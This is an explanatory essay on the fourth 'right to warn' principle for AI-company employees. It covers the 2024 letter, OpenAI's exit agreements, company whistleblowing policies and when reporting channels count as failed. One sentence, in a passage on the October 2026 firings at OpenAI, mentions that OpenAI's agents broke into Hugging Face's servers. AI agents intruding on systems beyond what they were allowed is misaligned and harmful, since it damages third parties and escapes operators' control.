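# Publishing confidential AI risk information as a last resort: the fourth right-to-warn principle

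## The 2024 letter and the dispute it came from

Under the fourth right-to-warn principle, an AI company would promise not to retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about the risks of AI after other processes have failed. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies asked AI companies to make this promise in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, released on 4 June 2024.

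Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there after previously working at Anthropic, a rival company. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that his former colleagues feared retaliation. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Nanda's reasons for signing differed from Kokotajlo's. He wrote in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #8*, that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic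 and wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every leading laboratory.

The signatories asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding economic benefits that have already vested.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
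3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

A risk-related concern, in this context, is an argument that an AI system is causing harm or could cause it.

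### The legal terms

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract in which an employee promises not to pass on the employer's confidential information, meaning any non-public information about the company. A trade secret is confidential information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A method of training models that competitors would pay to learn could be a trade secret. A manager's decision to shorten a safety test is also confidential, but its secrecy may not have that kind of commercial value.

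A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover criticism based entirely on published facts. An engineer who quotes an unpublished test result to a journalist breaks a confidentiality agreement. If the same engineer calls the company's published safety plan inadequate, that would break only a non-disparagement agreement.

Retaliation is any penalty for a disclosure, such as dismissal, loss of equity, a lawsuit or exclusion from future work. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to retaliate against people who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in certain ways. An employee can raise a concern through an internal channel, which runs inside the company up to its board, or through an external channel, which leads in confidence to a regulator or another outside body. The employee can also make a public disclosure, for instance through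 a journalist or a post online. A law can protect a report to a regulator but not the disclosure of the same facts to a newspaper.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter followed a dispute over what people could say after they left OpenAI. Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. Business Insider noted that equity often makes up most of the pay. OpenAI made departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company.

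Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. His leaving papers contained a non-disparagement clause. He understood from the papers and his correspondence with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign, and he refused. He valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites an 11 May comment on the online forum LessWrong in which he put it at about 85% of his family's net worth.

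Six days after that comment, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox published the terms of the agreement. She wrote that former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted the same day in Willison, 2024). Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy clause partly explains why outsiders had heard so little about these terms, even though more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to a LessWrong estimate that AIWI cite.

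OpenAI retreated within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* covers his apology alongside Piper's second report, which appeared four days later and drew on leaked company documents. Gizmodo, citing the same leak, reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. His signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

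On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

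OpenAI told some former employees that it was releasing them from the clause, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Zvi pointed out that a statement of intent is less reassuring than a release. Neither kind of message freed anyone from confidentiality. Kokotajlo, who had turned down the exit agreement, wrote on LessWrong that he was still "under confidentiality obligations" from the contract he signed when he joined.

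When the letter came out, Hilton explained that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had also allowed the company to take vested equity from employees it dismissed for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had recently withdrawn that term too, and Hilton credited the company for doing so. But an employee who disclosed confidential information could still expect to be fired and sued for damages.

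### The signatories' argument

The right-to-warn letter is short, and its reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large various risks are. They have weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society.
2. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and special structures of corporate governance do not change that enough.
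3. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies, which may be the very bodies failing to act.
4. Ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet regulates many of the risks in question.

The signatories conclude that until governments oversee the companies effectively, the public must rely largely on current and former employees to hold the companies accountable. They also conclude that the companies should stop silencing those employees.

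Hilton illustrated the claim about hidden information with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of commitments on testing its models for dangerous abilities. He thought the framework was well drafted, but the public had no good way to find out whether the company was following it. If a testing team was given too little time to finish its work, hardly anyone outside the team would know.

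The doubt about corporate governance clearly applied to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Its board dismissed Altman in late 2023, but he returned within days. Helen Toner, a member of that board, later said that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. A Washington Post story on the letter, which Stars and Stripes (2024) carried, repeated her account. If she is right, the directors lacked information they needed to supervise those processes. An internal channel that ends at the board also depends on the board's power to act on the concerns it receives.

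Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in a podcast interview that the company gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Zvi, who summarised the interview, stressed that this was one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied. Aschenbrenner's account is weak evidence about OpenAI's general practice, but it was the kind of story the signatories had in mind when they wrote of reasonably fearing retaliation.

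Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, disputed the premise about whistleblower law. He argued that about 45 US states, including California, recognise public policy exceptions that can cover an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, even where nobody has broken a law (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes state law less favourably, as patchy and mostly limited to reports of legal violations, and notes that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Kohn may well be right that the signatories overstated the gap, but he was discussing employees who raise concerns with the authorities, so it remains unclear what happens to an employee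 who goes to the press.

The four premises show that employees need some way to reach people outside the company, but not that those people must be the general public. A competent regulator that received the information in confidence would address most of the complaint. The case for going public depends on the qualification about government oversight, so it weakens as that oversight improves. The signatories accept this, agreeing that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

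### How the companies responded

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded on the day the letter appeared. She said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology", and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. The fuller statement sent to Android Authority (2024) also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee as avenues for employees' concerns. The hotline had opened that spring, and the committee was only days old. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), board members and the company's own safety leaders ran the committee. Held neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. The two avenues partly met the second principle, but both led to people inside OpenAI, whereas the signatories had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an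 independent organisation.

A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not answer TIME, which found no public comment from it on the letter. Anthropic, whose only link to the signatories was that Nanda had worked there, did not immediately reply to the Washington Post. But Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, joined the online argument and mentioned that the company had an anonymous hotline for reports that it was not complying with its own safety policy.

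Anthropic had to explain its own contracts a month later. According to AIWI, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda disclosed that he had signed such an agreement in 2022 in return for a cash payment, with no equity at stake. When he asked, Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement clause and the requirement to keep it secret.

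### Why the fourth principle was the contested one

By June 2024, OpenAI had already conceded much of what the first principle demanded, and its hotline was at least a token step towards the second. Zvi thought the first three principles "should be entirely uncontroversial", though he wished the companies luck with the culture of open criticism. He wrote that the fourth "is asking a lot".

Few people were willing to defend a lifelong ban on criticism backed by a threat to someone's savings. Confidentiality is easier to defend because nearly every company has legitimate reasons to want it. Safety researchers do too, since colleagues admit them to sensitive meetings trusting them to keep what they hear confidential. But confidentiality also restricted warnings more than the non-disparagement clause did. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement, observed that confidentiality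 agreements already prohibited any criticism based on what a person had seen inside a laboratory. The non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. An employee whom OpenAI had released from that clause could call the company reckless, but still could not publish the test result that had led her to think so.

The fourth principle would remove the penalty for publishing confidential AI risk information as a last resort. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI immediately objected that this would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement. Saunders and Ziegler saw the principle mainly as a way to press companies to build a reporting process that employees would use, since a company that faces no consequence for failing to build one has little reason to start.

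## What the fourth principle asks companies to promise

The fourth principle has one sentence that states a promise and three that qualify it, and much of the disagreement about the principle comes from how these sentences fit together. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders calls the four demands "principles, not laws" and expects companies to work out the details when they adopt them. But he also thinks employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly keeping to them, which requires the main terms to have a reasonably settled meaning.

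### Who could speak

The promise would cover "current and former employees". Former employees need it because confidentiality duties, and sometimes limits on criticism, continue after they leave. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just left Google, posted a clause from his 2024 confidentiality agreement that he said "forbids any criticism forever". According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged.

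The signatories did not mention contractors, although a contractor who tests a model may see the same evidence as an employee. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers agents, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. A bill pending in the US Congress would also protect independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The signatories' reasoning does not depend on employment status, so a company that accepted the principle would have little reason to exclude contractors.

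### What they could disclose

The definition of a risk-related concern sets no minimum severity and doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. An engineer's worry about a biased hiring tool therefore qualifies just as much as a worry about a model that could help design weapons.

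The definition also doesn't require the employee to be right, or even to have good grounds. OpenAI protects only reports made in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Zvi thought any sane version of the fourth principle would have to deal harshly with people who turned out to be wrong or who shared more than necessary. Requiring a reasonable belief would address part of that worry without severely punishing people for honest mistakes.

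Saunders reads the fourth principle as covering "All Confidential Information related to a concern", including internal discussions, details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage, and trade secrets. In one of his examples of misuse, an employee fills in a whistleblower form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping that someone will leak it.

### How this differs from the third principle

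Under the third principle, too, employees could raise concerns with the public, and they would not have to try another route first. But the signatories made that freedom conditional on appropriate protection for "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests". They put no such condition in the fourth. Saunders assigns a type of information to each principle:

| Principle | Information, as Saunders reads it | Who could receive it | Must staff try another route first? |
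|---|---|---|---|
| First | Public information, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Anyone | No |
| Second | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation | No |
| Third | The same, excluding trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public and the bodies above | No |
| Fourth | All confidential information related to a concern | The public | Yes, once an adequate process exists |

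The third principle would already allow many of the disclosures people associate with the fourth. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell one another that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. The third principle would let an employee repeat this in public immediately, because it would give competitors nothing they could use.

The fourth principle matters most when the evidence for a concern is itself a trade secret. It also matters when a company defines intellectual property so broadly that the third principle permits very little, and Saunders warns that companies have an incentive to do this to keep everything quiet. He defines a trade secret fairly narrowly, as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, harming the company's competitive position. A company's lawyers might define the term more broadly,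 and might also argue that an internal report is the company's copyright even when it contains no trade secret.

OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets when it announced its current policy. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets unless they have a legal right to. That resembles the limit in the third principle, but OpenAI's rules are stricter because they list "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, whether or not the information is a trade secret. The company promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports to outside authorities, but it mentions protection for disclosure to the public only in an appendix on European law.

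### What counts as sharing publicly

Talking to a reporter or posting online is clearly public sharing, but giving information in confidence to an outside safety organisation is not. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the difference matters. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

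Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, their former colleagues could only guess what was still allowed. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI replied that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders do not know exactly what the researchers shared, so they cannot say who is right.

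If Korbak's account of the reason is correct, the fourth principle would not have protected him, because METR is not the public. The second and third principles would be closer to his case, since both mention an independent organisation with relevant expertise. But neither the third nor the fourth would cover an employee who gave such an organisation a trade secret outside any official process. The third would not apply because the information was a trade secret, and the fourth because she had not published it. It would be strange for a company to allow her to tell a newspaper but punish her for telling a discreet group of experts. A company could fix this by promising not to retaliate against people who share the information "outside the company".

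### What retaliation includes

The signatories did not define retaliation. OpenAI defines it as any adverse action it takes because someone used their rights under its policy, or to deter people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and isolation, but not lawsuits or loss of equity. Because the policy gives staff no general right to go to the press, OpenAI could fire someone for leaking to the media without calling it retaliation.

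Only current employees can be fired, but former employees can also lose equity, and a promise about vested equity would not prevent every such loss. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest. He said the company offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit papers, but he refused. Even vested equity is of limited use to someone who cannot sell it. CNBC reporting from 2024, which Zvi quoted, found that in at least two share sales OpenAI let former employees sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would exclude critics from such sales altogether.

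A suit for damages could cost an employee more than her job and her shares together, and a company can bring one long after she has left. Blacklisting makes it harder for her to find other work. A company can promise not to warn other employers about her, but it has no control over whether they hire her.

Zvi thought some of these penalties were easier to rule out than others. He thought it "highly reasonable" to ask companies, at a minimum, not to sue or blackball someone for sounding the alarm, but he thought the whole principle went too far. The distinction makes sense, since a company that no longer trusts an employee with its secrets has a reason to dismiss her, and dismissal is enough to cut off her access. Suing her or keeping her from other jobs goes further and mainly serves to punish her and deter others. Zvi did not say whether he would also rule out taking away her equity. Vested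 equity is pay for work already done, so taking it away looks more like a fine than a dismissal.

For disclosures that a company would still punish, he proposed an honour system in which an employee who thinks the danger is grave enough breaks the rules and accepts the consequences. That would discourage frivolous leaks, but also warnings from people who have good evidence and cannot afford to lose their income.

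Some reactions are too informal for any promise to prevent. Barnes, in comments that Zvi reproduced, said that AI companies could become less keen to collaborate with a critic on research, enforce confidentiality against her more strictly or make life harder for her friends on the staff. Achiam expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers announced that they might leak. That exclusion would be retaliation if a manager ordered it as a punishment, but a company cannot promise that colleagues will keep confiding in someone.

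Zvi doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible. Employees might also be unable to enforce one, since internal policies do not normally create legal rights, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

### Before and after an adequate process exists

Employees remain free to report concerns to the public as long as the company lacks an adequate anonymous process, meaning one that reaches all the bodies named in the second principle. Once the company has such a process, employees must use it "initially" and can go public only if it fails. In both cases, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

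An anonymous hotline is therefore not enough by itself. Saunders favours a system that sends each report simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the subject falls within its remit, and to a technical expert in a government body without regulatory powers. He contrasts this with a phone line to one director who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. OpenAI's Integrity Line is better than that phone line, since the company says it cannot identify anonymous reporters. But OpenAI's compliance team manages the line and decides whether to refer safety concerns to a board committee. Staff may approach the authorities separately, but the policy includes no independent organisation. By the signatories' standard, OpenAI probably still lacks an adequate process, so its employees would remain free to take their concerns to the public.

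It is unclear how far that freedom extends. The principle's opening sentence refers to "confidential information", but for this interim period the signatories mention only employees' freedom to report "their concerns". On a narrow reading, an employee could tell a newspaper that her company tests its models too hastily, but could not hand over the test results until she had tried the available routes and they had failed.

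That reading would make the interim freedom almost redundant, because the third principle already allows employees to raise concerns publicly. It also fits poorly with the warning against releasing confidential information "unnecessarily" when reporting a concern, which implies that such a release is sometimes necessary. And an employee often cannot state a concern without disclosing something confidential, such as the fact that her company skipped a test.

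The broader reading is more convincing, but it would let an employee disclose only the facts needed to explain her concern, and any documents needed to make those facts believable. The word "retain" is still somewhat awkward, because it implies that employees already have this freedom, while the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements had taken it away. A company could remove the doubt by promising to protect "concerns and the confidential information needed to support them".

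### A test case

Saunders illustrates the fourth principle with an employee called Eve at a fictional company, AICorp. In his good example, Eve reports a concern through the anonymous process. Company policy gives AICorp 30 days to say how it will address the concern, but it does not respond. Eve then talks to a reporter and shares as little confidential information as possible. In his bad example, she skips the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. Because she does two things wrong, it is hard to tell whether she would lose the company's protection for either one alone.

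Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has released a model without finishing a dangerous-capability test it had promised in its published safety framework. Such a test checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. The engineer reports the problem through the company's anonymous channel and hears nothing for 30 days. She then gives a reporter the internal test summary, with the technical methods removed.

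Suppose the channel reaches all the bodies the signatories asked for and the company had promised a reply within 30 days. The engineer is a current employee, and she used the required process before going to the press. Her information is risk-related because an unfinished test leaves open whether the model could cause serious harm. Handing over a document was reasonable, though the company might object that she could have described the problem without one. The company could easily deny an unsupported claim, and she removed the part not needed to show that the test was unfinished. The fourth principle would therefore protect her from dismissal, loss of equity, a lawsuit and blacklisting. Under the minimum that Zvi considered reasonable, the company could still dismiss her.

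If she had gone straight to the reporter, she would have lost the fourth principle's protection, because she had an adequate process and did not use it. She might still have had a claim under the third principle if the summary contained no trade secrets or other protected intellectual property. If the company had offered only a hotline to one director, she would not have had to try it first.

If she left the technical methods in the summary, she would not automatically lose her protection, because the fourth principle contains no exception for trade secrets. But including them would be an unnecessary release, since the reporter can understand that the company stopped the test early without them. If the company had instead finished the test but used a method that could not detect the danger, she might have to disclose part of the method to explain the concern. The fourth principle could then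 protect a disclosure that the third would not.

The published framework makes her claim easier to check, but under the fourth principle she could raise the same concern even if the company had never promised the test. She would then have to argue that the test was needed, so it would be harder to persuade readers that the company had done something wrong.

The signatories did not say whether a process has failed when it produces an answer the employee thinks is wrong. For example, the company might reply on day 20 that senior staff considered the missing test and decided the release was safe without it. That would be a reasoned refusal rather than silence, and OpenAI warns employees that not every safety concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

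Finally, the engineer might be mistaken. Another team may have completed the test and filed the results where she could not see them. Read literally, the fourth principle would still protect her, because she had an argument that the system could cause harm and followed the required steps. With a reasonable-belief condition, her protection would depend on what she knew and whether she had made a sensible effort to check.

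## When internal and regulator channels count as having failed

The signatories did not define a failed process, so an employee relying on the fourth principle has to judge for herself whether she has reached the last resort. Her company may have no suitable channel, or she may use one and get no answer in time, or an answer that doesn't address what she reported. The company may punish her for reporting, or it may investigate properly and conclude that she is wrong. The principle's wording covers most of these situations reasonably well but gives little guidance on the last.

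### Missing channels, silence and empty answers

The simplest case is a missing channel, because employees may then go to the public without waiting for anything to fail. Read literally, the principle lets an employee ignore a good internal channel merely because it does not reach an independent organisation. She would still be wise to try it, since releasing confidential information is hard to justify as necessary if an email to a director might have solved the problem.

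Silence fits the ordinary meaning of "failed", and Saunders used it as his example. But the 30-day limit in that example came from the imaginary company's own policy. The signatories set no deadline, so if a company sets none either, its employees have no fixed date after which silence counts as failure. European Union law, by comparison, gives companies up to three months to respond. How long an employee should wait also depends on the danger. Thirty days is reasonable for a gap in the safety records but too long if the company plans to release the model within days, and the signatories made no exception for emergencies.

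A regulator's silence is harder to interpret than a company's, because investigators often cannot tell the person who reported a problem what they are doing about it. The signatories wanted a process with several recipients but did not say whether one or all of them must fail before publication is justified. The more sensible reading is that the process has failed only when no recipient is dealing with the concern. If the board ignores a report but a regulator has opened an inquiry, publication would be premature.

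A channel can also fail when the reply is prompt but doesn't address the concern. Suppose the engineer who reported an unfinished safety test hears only that the company takes safety seriously. If that counted as a response, any company could defeat the fourth principle with a form letter. Saunders thinks nobody should need to go public where other processes are "fair and responsive", and a reply that ignores the substance of the report is neither. In an adequate reply, the company would say whether it finished the test and, if not, why it considered the release safe.

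### Punishment

The signatories did not list punishment as a kind of failure, but they asked for anonymity to prevent it. A channel that gets people dismissed for using it is therefore not an adequate process, even if somebody reads every report.

But punishing an employee and ignoring her concern are separate wrongs. A company might fix the flaw she found and still demote her for going over her manager's head. She would then have good reason to tell the public about the demotion, but little reason to publish details of a flaw that has been fixed. Saunders wants companies to tolerate public criticism of the reporting process, which would cover disclosing the demotion.

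### When the company investigates and disagrees

Now suppose the company interviews everyone involved and sends the engineer a careful explanation of why it thinks the model is safe. She reads it and still believes the model is dangerous.

If the process exists to remove dangers, an employee whose concern was rejected may believe it has failed. The signatories' distrust of the companies supports her view, since a company with money at stake may be persuaded by weak reasons. But on this view, any employee who lost an argument could go to the press, and having to use the process first would only delay her.

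The alternative is to ask whether the company gave her concern a fair hearing, whatever it decided. Saunders' phrase "fair and responsive" suggests this test, and OpenAI takes the same approach in its Raising Concerns Policy. The company asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is good advice for everyday disputes, but it has a weakness as a test of whether a channel has failed, because the executives who made the decision will usually believe they met all three conditions.

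A fair hearing is the better standard, but only if someone without a stake in the decision has also seen the evidence. If an independent expert body examines the engineer's report and agrees with the company, the process has worked and she should not publish. If the body agrees with her and the company still refuses to act, the process has failed. When only the company has investigated, nobody can tell whether its disagreement is reasonable or self-serving, so she should be able to take her report to an independent body before anyone decides whether she may go public.

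Independent experts cannot settle every dispute, though. The engineer and her managers might agree that a model has a small chance of helping someone build a weapon, and disagree only about whether that chance is acceptable. That is not a technical question, and the people who would bear the risk have some claim to hear about it. The signatories' argument about public accountability is most persuasive in such cases, but their wording offers little help, because a company that has openly weighed a risk and accepted it has not obviously failed at anything.

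### What an adequate process prevents

Each part of the signatories' test deals with a different way a company could bury a report. Anonymity stops managers from punishing the author. The signatories asked for it to be verifiable because an employee who has to take the company's word for it has little protection if the company is the problem. A reporting platform run by an outside firm, which staff can open on their own devices, would partly meet this requirement. It would not help much if the report concerned a test that only four people worked on, since its content would point to the author.

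A route to the board stops middle managers and executives from filtering out bad news and reaches the people who can overrule the chief executive. A route to regulators keeps the company from having the final word, and regulators may have legal powers to demand documents. But many AI risks fall outside any regulator's remit, and a regulator may lack the technical staff to assess a model. Saunders wants the independent organisation to fill that gap. It should have no incentive to please the company, but it should have a duty to keep what it learns confidential.

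Saunders favours sending reports to the board and the outside recipients at the same time, which keeps the directors from filtering them. If the board saw a report first and decided whether to pass it on, outside recipients would hear only about problems the directors were willing to admit.

### Warning the public without publishing the details

In Saunders' proposal, the independent organisation could issue its own public warning. It would say that several people had recently raised concerns with it in confidence, that it could not give details, and that it believed the company was acting irresponsibly on a named issue, such as security or testing. The documents and the employees' names would stay private.

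Readers cannot check the evidence behind such a warning, so its credibility depends on the organisation's reputation, and the company could deny it. An organisation that raised a false alarm would lose much of its influence, which gives it a reason to be careful but perhaps also to stay silent in doubtful cases. Even so, a warning from experts who have seen the evidence would often be more convincing than an anonymous leak, and it would give journalists and legislators a specific question to put to the company.

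Anthropic has promised something that partly resembles this. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of commitments on managing catastrophic risk, the company publishes regular risk reports and in some circumstances sends less redacted versions to outside reviewers. The reviewers publish their own assessment, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the company's reasoning, judge whether its redactions are justified, and say whether the hidden material affects their disagreement with the company.

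An outside review is compulsory only when a risk report covers a model above a high capability threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, requests one. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. The larger difference from Saunders' proposal is that the reviewers assess a document written by the company. Anthropic has not given its employees a way to send the reviewers concerns that the document omits.

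### The companies' policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy for reporting safety problems, and neither policy describes a process that meets the signatories' test.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives them | The compliance team, which can refer them to senior leaders or a board committee | The executive responsible for the policy, or at least one other executive who does not report to that person |
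| Anonymity | The company says that it cannot trace anonymous reports | Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider's tool |
| Deadline | None for safety concerns | A "prompt" investigation, with no number of days |
| Disclosure to the public | Counts media leaks as misconduct, but notes that EU law protects some disclosures | Allows public criticism on safety, but does not permit staff to publish confidential information |

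At OpenAI, the deadline depends on how the company classifies the report. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. The policy lists failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. An engineer who reports a skipped test might therefore get an update within 30 days if someone skipped it on purpose but wait indefinitely if it was an oversight, and she may not know which it was.

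OpenAI's review of a safety concern is also limited in scope. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making or have made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter without deciding whether their decision was correct, and OpenAI does not consider the review a formal investigation. In its January 2026 assessment of the policy, AIWI found that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no way to appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI still considered the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

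Anthropic's channel covers less. Employees can use it to report that the company is breaking its safety policy, but not that the policy itself is too weak. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other kinds of misconduct fall under internal policies that the company had not released. At first, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, and reports about that officer went to the company's president. Anthropic (2026) later added more recipients and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The recipients of a report about the officer must now include a director.

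In other cases Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates, and the company promises to notify it promptly only after an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic then decides whether to announce the breach publicly. Its promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to block safety concerns comes close to the first right-to-warn principle, but it does not release anyone from confidentiality.

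Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies. DeepMind's staff can use the channels in Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation. xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). However, a policy can be published even if only employees can use it. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, preferred not to answer.

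Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for AI companies to publish these policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories. By January 2026, it still counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

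Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders judge its rules, but not whether the company follows them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. None received any credit for independent certification of its reporting system, and only three received any for provisions specific to AI safety.

No company appears to have accepted the fourth principle. OpenAI's ban on media leaks conflicts with it because the ban applies even to an employee who has tried every internal route, unless a law protects her.

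### Two dismissals at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner's account, as Zvi summarised it, contains two possible failures. He first shared a memo inside OpenAI warning of foreign, especially Chinese, espionage, and the company did not respond. He sent it to the board only after a serious security incident. He said that human resources, which gave him an official warning, called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

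OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking a document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said that he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a date it had already made public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. In July 2024 a company spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with how he described its security.

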